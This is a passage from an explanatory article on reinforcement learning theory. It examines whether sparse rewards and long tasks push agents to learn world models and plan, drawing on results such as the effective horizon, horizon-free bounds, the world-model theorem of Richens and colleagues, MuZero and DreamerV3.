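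Looking further ahead matters when an early reward is misleading. Suppose the silent safe gives a reward of 1 if it opens, but also gives 0.75 immediately for one wrong first digit. If the lookahead k is shorter than the full combination length T, the right first digit appears to be worth at most 0.1, so GORP takes the 0.75. It chooses correctly only when k = T. With a shorter lookahead, repeating the random play more times doesn't correct the error.

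### Does the effective horizon predict real training?

To test the measure, Laidlaw and colleagues assembled BRIDGE, a set of 155 deterministic environments: 67 based on Atari games, 55 on levels from the Procgen game collection, and 33 on MiniGrid worlds. For each environment, a program listed every state an agent could reach, up to tens of millions, along with the result of every action. The researchers could then calculate the exact value of each action under random play.

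In 104 of the 155 environments, an agent can act optimally by always choosing the action that would have the highest expected return if every later action were random. PPO found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of these 104 environments (77%), but in only 15 of the other 51 (29%). In those 15, looking a few steps ahead before assuming random play was enough to act optimally.

They then compared several formulas for how much training is needed with how much PPO needed in the environments where it succeeded. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a formula put the environments in the right order of difficulty.

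| Formula for the cost of learning | Rank correlation with PPO's needs | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon, T²Aᴴ | 0.81 | Factor of 31 |
| Planning window, ignoring all later rewards | 0.69 | Factor of 110,000 |
| Number of states × actions × steps | 0.26 | Factor of 20 |
| Worst case, T·Aᵀ/2 | 0.24 | Factor of 72 billion |

The amounts of training data that PPO and DQN needed had a correlation of 0.77, so the effective horizon predicted PPO's requirement about as well as DQN's did. The planning window does worse partly because it counts the third safe as a full-length problem. The effective horizon also predicted much of the effect of adding intermediate rewards or starting from a pre-trained policy.

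The environments were short, with limits of 10 to 200 steps. Most of the Atari games allowed two actions per second, so 50 steps of Freeway is 25 seconds of play. Laidlaw and colleagues left out environments with too many states to list, and learning may well work differently in those. They couldn't calculate H for full-length Atari games, but they ran GORP on seven of them. GORP beat both PPO and DQN in two games and one of them in three more.

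H also does not account for generalization, where an agent uses what it learned in one state to act well in similar ones. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies policies that get better at reaching distant goals after training on nearby ones. Such a learner may need few or no attempts at the long task itself, even if the task's effective horizon is high.

### Adding chance

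GORP learns a fixed list of actions, so it fails when the same action can have different results. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues made the BRIDGE environments unpredictable by giving each step a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. In more than half of them, an agent could still get at least 95% of the best possible return by choosing, at each step, the action with the highest expected return if all later actions were random.

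Their new algorithm, SQIRL, replaces GORP's averages with predictions from a neural network. At each step of the task, it collects attempts that follow the policy learned so far and then continue at random. It trains the network on these attempts to predict the later reward from a state and an action. If k is greater than 1, it retrains the network k − 1 times, each time to predict the immediate reward plus the best predicted value in the next state. Then it fixes the policy for that step and moves to the next one. The network can estimate values in unvisited states if they resemble the ones in its training data.

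SQIRL solved 69 of the 155 environments, compared with 96 for PPO, 76 for DQN and 26 for GORP. It solved 85% of those that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed to solve. The correlation between the numbers of steps that SQIRL and PPO needed was 0.83, compared with 0.48 for PPO and DQN. This suggests that deep RL often succeeds for the same reason as SQIRL. However, Laidlaw and colleagues chose k and m separately for each environment, trying k from 1 to 5.

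### Do longer tasks need more attempts?

A separate line of theory studies how much harder longer tasks are for a learner that explores systematically instead of at random. If each step can give a reward of up to 1, the total reward for a thousand-step task can be a thousand times that of a one-step task, and losing 0.1 means something different in each. To make the comparison fair, theorists limit the total reward for an attempt to 1, however it is spread across the steps. This also allows for a single large reward at the end.

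In 2018 Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that the number of attempts must still grow in proportion to T. Wang, Du and colleagues disproved this in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), showing that the number has to grow only with a power of the logarithm of T. A longer attempt also provides more data, since the agent sees the same rules at work more times. Their algorithm uses what it observed under one policy to simulate attempts under others. It compares a set of policies large enough to guarantee that at least one is nearly optimal, which takes exponential computing time.

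Zhang, Ji and Du (2020), in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, found an efficient algorithm and bounded its *regret*, the total reward the learner misses over K attempts compared with the best policy. In a world with S states and A actions, their bound nearly matches the least possible regret for one-step tasks, about √(SAK), once K is large. Li, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*, completely removed the dependence on the task length T, but their method needed a number of attempts exponential in S. *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2022) reduced this to a polynomial. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, then matched the one-step rate for large K with no dependence on T.

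| Result | Attempts needed for error ε, or regret over K attempts | Role of T |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | S⁵A⁴/ε³ attempts | Logarithmic |
| Zhang and colleagues | √(SAK) + S²A regret | Logarithmic |
| Li and colleagues | (SA)^O(S)/ε⁵ attempts | None |
| *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* | √(S⁹A³K) regret | None |
| Zhou and colleagues | √(SAK) + S⁸A³ regret | None |

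These formulas omit constants and logarithmic factors. They count attempts, so a task that is ten times longer still takes ten times as many steps per attempt. They also assume that the rules of the world stay the same throughout an attempt. If the rules can change at every step, there is T times as much to learn, and Zhang and colleagues note that a factor of √T in the regret is then unavoidable.

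The number of states is a bigger problem. The DoorKey world with 30 squares has about 7,200 states and seven actions, which makes S²A about 363 million and S⁸A³ about 2.5 × 10³³. Regret can't exceed 1 per attempt, so the newest bound gives no useful limit for DoorKey until after more attempts than any robot will ever make. The bounds show that length alone need not make learning hard, but long tasks with many states may still be hard.

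If every string of digits counts as a separate state, the silent safe has over a million states, and the bounds are no help. If the learner can see whether its digits have been right so far, there are only eight states: zero to five right digits, a mistake, and an open safe. With eight states, R-MAX, an algorithm that assumes every untried action gives the maximum reward, needs at most S × A × T = 480 key presses. Random exploration would still take hundreds of thousands of attempts. PPO and DQN explore largely at random, which is why the effective horizon describes them better than these bounds do.

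### Whose lookahead is it?

The learning algorithm does the lookahead that H measures. GORP tries out action sequences in the real environment during training, without a world model, and outputs a list of actions. The silent safe has the highest effective horizon possible in six steps, yet its trained policy is a list of six digits to enter. SQIRL's agent takes the action with the highest estimated value, so its policy doesn't look ahead either.

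A high H therefore means that a task is hard to learn, but it is no reason to expect a network trained on the task to search. It may even weaken the pressure towards search, because a partly learned search procedure will rarely improve the score when nearly every attempt earns 0.

Search can be useful even when H is low. In the SHA-256 game, about half of random attempts win from any given starting string. With four playouts per action, GORP would usually find a winning list of ten moves for that string, so H is at most about 3. But the list works only for that string, so a network given a new string still has to look ahead.

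## Do sparse rewards force an agent to model the world and plan?

The silent safe belongs to a family of problems that RL theorists call *combination locks*, in which only one sequence of actions earns a reward. With A actions and T steps, an agent that acts at random opens the lock with probability A⁻ᵀ. For four actions and 20 steps, that is about one in 1.1 trillion, so an agent that made a million random attempts would have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of seeing the reward.

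According to the alignment argument, a task like this favours agents that model the world and plan, but training can favour one network over another only if their rewards differ. Suppose an agent uses temporal-difference learning, its value estimates all start at zero, and every attempt earns nothing. Each update then adds α(0 + γ·0 − 0) = 0, so the estimates never change. Methods that adjust the policy directly also fail to learn, because they make an action more likely when it leads to a better result than expected, and here all the results are equal. With extremely sparse rewards, agents therefore fail at first, and planning gives no advantage until some attempt succeeds.

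### Searching with nothing to find

The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge was for years the standard example of this problem. To score any points, the player has to go down a ladder, cross a rope, get past a rolling skull and climb up to a key, which random play almost never achieves.

MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, learns a model of each game and runs a tree search with it before every move. It did extremely well on most Atari games but scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, where the human average is about 4,750. Its search ranks moves by the rewards and values its model predicts. A model trained only on rewards of zero learns to predict zero for every move, so the search has no basis for ranking one above another.

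Go-Explore, which Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues introduced in 2019, averaged more than 43,000 points without learning a world model. It kept an archive of different-looking game screens, with a saved copy of the game at each one. It repeatedly restored a copy, played at random from there, and added any new screens to the archive. A neural network then learned to reproduce the best routes.

Saving progress turns one long lock into many short ones. If each correct move in the 20-step lock leads to a new screen and each wrong move doesn't, an agent that always restarts from its newest screen needs about four tries per step, or 80 in total. If wrong moves also lead to new screens, the archive fills up with dead ends and the problem is exponential again. Go-Explore needed a visible sign of progress, a weaker requirement than a reward. Its search took place during training, in the real game,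 and the network it trained only had to learn the result.

These are old results, and model-free agents have since beaten the human average too. DeepMind's Agent57 did so in 2020, helped by a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. The comparison still shows that searching at decision time doesn't solve the problem of finding the first reward.

### A theorem about agents with many goals

A better argument that capable agents need world models starts from the variety of their goals. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that receives a goal and acts to achieve it. The world has a finite number of states, and the agent has at least two actions to choose from. The agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other. The probabilities of what follows a given action in a given state never change.

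The simplest goals are to reach a given state or take a given action now, on the next step or eventually. A sequential goal puts several of these in order, and its *depth* n is the number of subgoals. A composite goal is met by achieving any one of several sequential goals. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

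An agent has *failure rate* δ if, for every composite goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 succeeds at least 60% of the time.

Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The main theorem is that anyone who can question such an agent can work out an estimate P̂ from its choices alone, with an error of at most

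$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For P = 0.5 and a perfect agent (δ = 0), the error is at most about 0.07 at depth 101 and about 0.007 at depth 10,001. Even if the agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9), the limits are 0.22 and 0.022.

If an action always has the same result, P is 0 or 1 and the recovered value is exact. But for a rare event with P = 0.01, the error at depth 101 can be 0.014, which is larger than P itself, so a fairly competent agent might treat the event as impossible.

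### Reading a probability off the agent's choices

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose the lock in DoorKey sticks, so that "toggle" opens the door 70% of the time, and the door locks itself again afterwards. An experimenter who doesn't know this figure offers the robot a choice:

1. Turn left first, then try the door 50 times and have it open *at most* k times.
2. Turn right first, then try the door 50 times and have it open *more than* k times.

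The robot can't change how often the lock sticks, so it can only pick the more likely alternative, and its first turn shows which one it picked. It turns right when k is small and left when k is large. A perfect robot switches at the median number of openings, 35, which gives the experimenter the estimate of 35/50 = 0.7. Each of the 50 tries counts as two subgoals (toggling the door and getting a particular result), and the first turn adds one more, so the goal has a depth of 101.

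A less competent robot may switch at a slightly wrong value of k. But with δ = 0.2, for instance, it can never pick an alternative whose chance is below 44%, so its switching point stays close to the median. The experimenter can recover the whole world model without looking inside the robot, by repeating the questions for every state, action and outcome.

The theorem also limits what an agent with a poor model can do. Suppose P is 0.5 and the estimate recovered from an agent's choices is off by more than 0.1. The bound then implies that the agent's failure rate exceeds 50% on at least one goal of depth 101 or less. This agrees with the earlier point that planning further ahead helps only while the model stays accurate.

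In a second theorem, however, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the next state while its choices reveal nothing about any transition probability. The agent has to know which action is most likely to produce the desired outcome, but not how likely that outcome is. If all actions had identical effects, any choice would be optimal, whether the outcome had a 10% chance or a 90% chance. An observer can never rule out this case by watching the agent's choices.

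### Testing the method

To test the method, Richens and colleagues generated a random world with 20 states and 5 actions and built each agent from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience. They used a simpler set of questions than the one in the proof. Agents with more experience could handle deeper goals, and the average error of the recovered models fell as n^(−1/2), where n is the greatest depth an agent could handle with an average failure rate of 4%.

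Asking the same agent about deeper goals helped less. For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.034 at depth 50, but then levelled off at 0.031. The remaining error probably came from the agents themselves, which had learned their worlds from limited data. The method worked well even though all the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions.

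However, these agents were model-based from the start. The experiment shows that the questions can recover a model an agent already has, but it gives no evidence about whether agents trained without a model develop one.

### What follows for sparse rewards

The theorem applies to any agent that is competent at enough goals, however it was trained, and it doesn't involve rewards. An agent that learned from plentiful feedback must therefore encode the same information as one that learned from rare successes.

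Depth also differs from the length of a task. "Eventually reach the green square" has depth 1, whether it takes ten steps or ten thousand. The proof also requires an agent that responds correctly to a range of goals for each transition, so the theorem doesn't cover a robot trained for a single goal, however distant. If the robot has only learned the rule "get the key, then open the door", we can infer very little from that rule about how often the lock sticks.

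The theorem also doesn't establish that the agent plans. Richens and colleagues state that they prove the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it. The robot with the sticky lock could answer all the questions by following a stored rule to turn left if k is at least 35. An experimenter can calculate P from this rule, but the robot never predicts what the door will do.

But the number of different goals grows so fast with depth that no network could store a separate rule for each. To handle them all, a network would have to compute its responses from something compact, and a world model is an obvious candidate. This seems to me the most promising argument from the theorem to internal search, but it requires the agent to have a huge variety of goals, which a sparse reward for one task doesn't provide. Even with that variety, the network might combine its knowledge with simple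 rules, as the Tower of Hanoi solution does, instead of comparing possible futures.

### Weaker agents and partial models

Two papers from 2026 relax the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random. For these agents, the failure rate has to be below one half, because an agent that always flips a coin between the two alternatives achieves at least half of the best success rate and reveals nothing. The guarantee is also a little weaker. For P = 0.5, a failure rate of zero and 50 tries, the error can be up to 0.11 instead of 0.07.

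Cifuentes also shows that simpler questions are enough. The experimenter can ask the robot to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. With the sticky lock, the robot prefers three openings in a row (a 34% chance) to a single failure (30%), but a single failure to four openings in a row (24%). From these two choices alone, the experimenter can infer that P is between 0.68 and 0.72.

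The same result holds when the agent can't see the whole state, and even when all states look identical to it. This is possible because the goals have no deadline. An agent that moves at random will eventually reach the door and toggle it as often as necessary, so only its first decision has to be chosen carefully. Cifuentes points out that the result may fail if the agent also has to be quick, and that it does fail if the goals refer to what the agent observes instead of to the true state. Most RL training gives the agent some incentive to be quick, through the discount factor.

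In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether any realistic agent meets the original assumption. They prove that if a deterministic agent is imperfect and chooses using only the current state and its goal, no upper bound below 100% on its failure rate holds at every depth. Small shortfalls multiply, so an agent that does 99% as well as possible on each subgoal does only 37% as well as possible on a chain of 100 subgoals, and less than 1% as well on a chain of 500.

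They therefore test one transition at a time. If the agent does well on goals that depend on a particular transition, its choices must reflect that transition's probability accurately, even if it gets other transitions wrong. In a small key-and-door world, this guaranteed an error of at most 0.67 percentage points at depth 100, compared with 5.31 from the original bound. But the tester needs the true probability, or a good estimate of it, to decide which transitions pass.

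Lu and colleagues then built a maze with 625 states. The agent took a nearly optimal route when they put a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, but it wandered and often got stuck in loops when they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed. These agents also planned with explicit models, so the result concerns where a model is reliable, not how it arises. It suggests that an agent can complete a long task with a world model that is accurate at a few bottlenecks and wrong almost everywhere else.

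### Using a model without searching when acting

Even an agent with an excellent world model doesn't have to use it for search. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, lists planning at the moment of action as only one use of a world model. The model can also help a learned policy act directly, or supply imagined experience for training a policy, as in the practice Murphy describes.

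DreamerV3 is a clear example of such training. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, built it from three networks that learn at the same time:

- The world model learns from recorded experience to predict what the agent will observe and what reward it will get.
- The critic is a value function.
- The actor is the policy. It learns from imagined sequences of 16 steps that the world model generates, with the critic's estimates standing in for everything after that.

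When DreamerV3 plays, it samples each action from the actor "without lookahead". Part of the world model still runs, but only to track the current situation.

The team tested DreamerV3 on collecting a diamond in Minecraft, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes. The player has to gather wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, and make better tools, in a new random world each time. All of the DreamerV3 agents found diamonds within 100 million steps, without human examples. The model-free methods run for comparison got as far as an iron pickaxe, the last item before the diamond, but never found a diamond. So learning a world model probably helped a great deal, but the agent didn't need a program that searched with the model during play. The actor might still do some search within its activations, although its three layers leave little room for it.

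The reward was also less sparse than the task suggests. The agent received +1 for each of 12 milestones, from the first log to the diamond, and could see which ones it had already reached. These intermediate rewards mattered because DreamerV3 uses a discount factor of 0.997, which gives a rough horizon of 333 steps, or 17 seconds of play. Discounting shrinks a reward 20 minutes (24,000 steps) away to about 5 × 10⁻³² of its value. With a reward only for the diamond, an agent at the start of the game would have had practically no incentive to work towards it.

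Most of the world model did not come from the reward either. Across 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues found that performance depended mainly on the training signal from reconstructing the agent's observations, which is available even without reward. The actor, by contrast, learns only from reward and a small bonus for acting unpredictably. If the agent never received a reward, only the bonus would remain, and training could produce a good model of the game along with a policy that plays it at random.

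Minecraft also contains a combination-lock problem, which DreamerV3 did not solve. Breaking a block normally requires holding down a button for hundreds of steps. Hafner and colleagues estimate that an untrained agent with 25 actions has about a 10⁻⁵⁶⁰ chance of doing this for 400 steps in a row. They followed earlier researchers and changed the game so that blocks break within a few steps.

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) instead trained its successor, Dreamer 4, on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, in which players were already holding the button down. The agent first learned to imitate the players, then improved by practising inside its world model, without playing the real game during training. It found diamonds in 0.7% of hour-long test games and made an iron pickaxe in 29%. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions,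 but the agent can look back over only 9.6 seconds of play. It didn't have to work out the order of the stages because a fixed list of prompts told it which item to get next.

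## When does a longer task favour learning a model?

A model that is slightly wrong about each step can be badly wrong about the hundredth, and a longer task gives these errors more room to build up. Designers of model-based agents therefore often keep imagined sequences short. DreamerV3 imagined only 16 steps at a time in Minecraft, where finding a diamond takes about 24,000. But a longer task can also make random exploration hopeless, which favours an agent with a model because it can plan its exploration.

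### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent follows a fixed policy, gets a reward between 0 and 1 at every step, and uses its model to predict the discounted total. Let ε be the largest error in the model's transition probabilities, found by adding up the absolute differences over all possible next states. If the model gives a 1% chance of slipping from state A to state B when the agent would really stay in A, then ε = 0.02, because one probability is 0.01 too high and another is 0.01 too low. Let ε_R be the largest error in the predicted reward for a single step. The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, limits the error in the predicted total:

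$$|V-\hat V| \le \frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The square comes from two effects. At each step the model assigns at most ε/2 of the probability to the wrong next states, and a wrong state can mean losing all the future reward, which is at most 1/(1−γ). The model can then repeat this error at every later step, and the discounted weights of those steps add up to at most another 1/(1−γ). An error in the reward affects only one step at a time, so it has only the second effect.

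Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the lemma exaggerates over long horizons, because it can count more misplaced probability than there is. After t steps, the predicted and true distributions still overlap by at least (1 − ε/2)ᵗ. Using this, they find the exact worst case:

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1-\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon/2)}$$

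For the 1% slip, with no error in the rewards, the two formulas give:

| Discount factor | Largest possible total | Simulation lemma | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 (9%) | 0.83 (8%) |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 (99%) | 49.7 (50%) |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 (999%) | 909 (91%) |

Lengthening the horizon from 10 steps to 100 therefore raises the worst-case error from 8% of the largest possible total reward to 50%. By a similar calculation, if a task gives a reward of 1 for success at the last step and nothing before, the model's predicted chance of success can be wrong by 10 percentage points after 10 steps and by 63 after 100.

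A wrong prediction doesn't always lead to a wrong decision. Lobel and Parr's worst case is a world with two states, neither of which the agent can ever leave, where the model wrongly predicts a slip from the rewarding state to the other one. The agent has nothing to decide, so the error doesn't reduce its reward. In general, an agent that follows the best policy according to its model loses at most twice the worst-case error, and it loses nothing if the best actions still look best under the model.

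### Planning less far ahead than the task lasts

An agent can limit the damage by planning with a smaller discount factor than the one used to score it. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, prove that if the agent plans with γ and its score depends on γ_eval, its loss is very likely to be at most

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}+\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2SA\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}.$$

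Here rewards are at most 1, n is the number of times the agent has observed each action in each state, and δ is the chance that the limit does not hold. The first term is the loss from neglecting distant rewards, which is zero when γ = γ_eval. The second is the loss from model errors, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data.

For given rewards, Π_γ is the set of policies that are optimal under at least one set of transition rules. If γ = 0, the best policy is to take the largest immediate reward, whatever the rules are, so errors in the model do no harm. As γ approaches 1, almost any policy could be optimal, so errors in the model can make many different bad policies look optimal. Jiang and colleagues compare this to overfitting, where a flexible statistical model fits the noise in a small sample.

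They tested the idea in 1,000 random worlds with ten states and two actions, with γ_eval = 0.99. The agents learned their models from 5 to 50 recorded attempts of ten steps each. On average, the best planning discount factor was between about 0.4 and 0.65, which means looking two or three steps ahead. The best factor increased with the amount of data in almost every world.

However, these worlds gave rewards at every step. If the only reward is 100 steps away, planning with γ = 0.6 shrinks it to about 6 × 10⁻²³ of its value, so it has practically no effect on the plan. Short plans can work in such a task only if something else, such as a value function, estimates the reward to come after the plan ends.

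The MBPO algorithm (Janner and colleagues, 2019) combines the two. It starts short imagined sequences from states the agent has visited, and trains a policy and a value function on a mixture of real and imagined experience. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) cites MBPO as a case where longer imagined sequences hurt performance, but also notes that MuZero kept improving with deeper search. The limit on length can vary. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) trains policies on long imagined sequences, using networks with enough memory for whole attempts of up to 1,000 steps.

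### Many goals and planned exploration

One advantage of a model is that it can be used for many goals. In Zhu's formulation, the next state depends on the environment and the action, and only the reward depends on the task. If someone moves the green square in DoorKey, the robot's knowledge of keys and doors is still correct, but most of its value estimates are wrong. A robot with a model can compute new estimates without further practice. This advantage grows with the number of goals, so a long task with a single goal doesn't give a model this advantage.

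Exploration depends more directly on length. R-MAX (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) explores by following the best plan in its optimistic model of the world. The plan either earns close to the best possible reward or takes the agent to an action it hasn't tried enough, which improves the model. This is how R-MAX can open the silent safe within 480 key presses if the agent can see whether its digits have been right so far. The experience that R-MAX needs grows polynomially with the length of the task and the number of states, while random exploration can need exponentially more.

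This comparison changes two things at once, since R-MAX has a model and also explores deliberately. Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, kept the deliberate exploration and dropped the model. Q-learning is a form of temporal-difference learning that estimates the value of each action in each state. With the usual exploration method, which occasionally takes a random action, it can need about A^(T/2) steps to learn, or a million for a combination lock with four actions and 20 steps. Jin and colleagues instead start every estimate at the highest possible value and use the update

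$$Q \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q+\alpha\,[\,r+V(s')+b\,], \qquad \alpha=\frac{T+1}{T+t}$$

where t counts how often the agent has taken that action in that state at that point in the attempt. The bonus b shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, so actions the agent has rarely tried look better than they are. The update size α also matters. With the more obvious choice of 1/t, old and inaccurate estimates keep too much influence, and learning can again take exponentially long.

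Over N steps in total, this algorithm's regret is about √(T³SAN), compared with about √(T²SAN) for the best model-based algorithms, which is the lowest possible. Its regret is therefore higher by a factor of √T, so it could need up to T times as much experience to reach a given average loss, or up to 100 times as much for a 100-step task. Longer tasks therefore favour models in this comparison, but only by a polynomial factor, and most of the exponential improvement came from the exploration bonus. These rates apply only after a great deal of experience, and only in worlds small enough for the agent to keep a table of states.

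In larger worlds, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018) prove in *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* that a model-free learner can need exponentially more attempts than a model-based one. In their example, each attempt lasts T steps, and the state has T variables with four possible values each. The model-based learner starts with a list of up to 2ᵀ candidate models, one of which is true, and needs a number of attempts that is only polynomial in T. The model-free learner is given the best policy and value function for every candidate. After far fewer than 2ᵀ attempts (2ᵀ is about a billion for T = 30), it can still have at least a one in three chance of ending up more than 0.5 below the best possible reward, when no attempt can earn more than 1.

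This result relies on Sun and colleagues' narrow definition of "model-free", which covers algorithms that get information about a state only through the outputs of a given set of policies or value functions. Such an algorithm can't tell two states apart if they produce the same outputs, even when they lead to different places. When the world is small enough to use a table, the outputs are enough to identify the state, so the result doesn't conflict with Jin and colleagues. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for any algorithm that needs much less memory than a full model would.

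Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a richer set of functions can reveal the state and close the gap. A large neural network that receives the whole state can represent a very rich set of such functions, so the theorem probably has little bearing on the networks in the alignment argument. The model-based learner also relies on a stronger assumption, that one of its candidate models describes the world correctly. Even with the right model, computing the best plan in worlds of this general kind is NP-hard.

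### What MuZero used its planning for

Hamrick and colleagues examined what a learned model is useful for. MuZero uses tree search to find better moves for its network to imitate, to choose moves while it collects training data, and to choose moves when it plays after training. They switched these uses on and off in eight tasks, including Go on a 9×9 board, Sokoban, Ms. Pacman and simulated robots. In the table, an untrained network scores 0% and the full MuZero scores 100%.

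| Where the agent used tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looked one step ahead in training) | 46.7% |
| Finding moves to imitate | 68.5% |
| Collecting training data | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and playing after training | 100% |

Search helped mostly during training. After training, it helped much only in Go and in Acrobot, a task where the agent swings up a jointed pendulum. Agents that looked only two steps ahead during training still did reasonably well, even in Sokoban and Go, although deeper search improved results in both.

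Compounding errors explain only part of this. When trained agents searched much more than usual, simulating 625 continuations per move, their median score fell by 4.7 percentage points. But replacing the learned model with the game's exact rules raised the median by only about 2 points. Performance collapsed when a search using the exact rules tried every move equally, because it kept relying on value estimates for moves the agent had rarely made, and those estimates were unreliable. An accurate model was therefore of little use without good value estimates, which may themselves make search unnecessary.

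These experiments date from 2020 and cover one task at a time. Even the weakest version of MuZero used a model to look one step ahead, so the experiments don't compare MuZero with a fully model-free agent.

### Newer comparisons on longer tasks

*Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on simulated robots that had to reach many different goals. The hardest goals in the longer tasks take 700 to 3,000 steps. The agents learned only from recorded data, up to 100 million steps of it, so models could not help with exploration.

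Park and colleagues' method, MAC, uses a model that predicts the result of ten actions at once. Simulating 100 steps then takes ten predictions instead of 100. If each prediction had a 1% slip, the overlap with the truth would be at least 90% instead of 37%, although longer jumps are harder to predict. MAC uses the model only to train its value function. To act, it generates 32 possible ten-action sequences and picks the one with the highest estimated value, without predicting the states they lead to. F-MPC, another method in the comparison, also uses a model that predicts the result of several actions at once, but plans with it while acting.

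| Task | Best model-free method | Best with a one-step model | F-MPC | MAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid in a medium maze | 98% | 27% | 18% | 36% |
| Humanoid in a giant maze | 82% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Moving two cubes | 95% | 25% | 37% | 100% |
| Moving eight cubes | 19% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 3×3 puzzle | 100% | 19% | 12% | 100% |
| 4×5 puzzle | 91% | 1% | 0% | 99% |

Planning while acting failed on all three longer tasks. Park and colleagues think it can't replace a value function that carries information back from distant rewards. But F-MPC's value function also differed from MAC's, since it described the behaviour in the recordings rather than the agent's own improved policy.

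The humanoid results show that the success of a learned model depends heavily on how predictable the robot's movements are. A walking robot's feet repeatedly hit the ground, which abruptly changes its movements, and Park and colleagues believe this is why the models failed. Although the giant maze is a long task, model-free learning did far better on it.

Chung, Lee and Oh (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models*, trained a model to directly predict the state any chosen number of steps ahead. On 25 long tasks, agents trained with this model succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 5% for a one-step model and 13% for a model-free method that learned from long stretches of the recordings. On 50 standard tasks, the success rates were 55% for the multi-step model, 45% for the one-step model and 52% for the model-free method. The multi-step model's lead over the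 model-free method was 3 points on the standard tasks and 9 on the long ones, while the one-step model trailed both methods on both sets.

The quality of the recordings mattered too. On 25 tasks where the recorded behaviour was poor, even the one-step model beat the model-free method, by 32% to 23%, because an agent with a model can simulate what its own policy would do instead of relying on the recorded behaviour. But in the giant humanoid maze, the model-free method won again, by 46% to 10% for the multi-step model. Chung and colleagues used their model only in training, so their finished agent, like DreamerV3, chooses each action with a policy network and doesn't look ahead.

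## Can value functions and learned skills replace search?

A perfect value function makes search at decision time unnecessary, however long the task, because the agent only has to take the action with the highest value.

Training can compute such values by *bootstrapping*, which means correcting one estimate with the help of another. Take a corridor of five squares. Stepping right from square 5 earns a reward of 1 and ends the attempt, and nothing else earns anything. The estimates all start at zero, and γ = 0.9. Each round of training gives every square a new estimate, based on the better of its two moves:

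$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a\,[\,r+\gamma V(s')\,]$$

| Round | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

At square 3, a step right is now worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and a step left 0.9 × 0.73 = 0.66, so the agent goes right. Each round used values only one step ahead, but five rounds gave the same result as a five-step search, and that result is stored in the values. A corridor of 5,000 squares would need 5,000 rounds, but the trained agent would still compare only two numbers per step.

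An agent that stores a value for each square has to know which square each move leads to. If it stores a value for every move in every square instead, it doesn't need to predict anything.

### How accurate do the values have to be?

Value functions must be more accurate in longer corridors. When the reward is 100 steps away and γ = 0.99, a step in the right direction is worth only 0.007 more than a step in the wrong one. At 1,000 steps and γ = 0.999, the difference is 0.0007, so an error of 0.0004 in each value could send the agent the wrong way.

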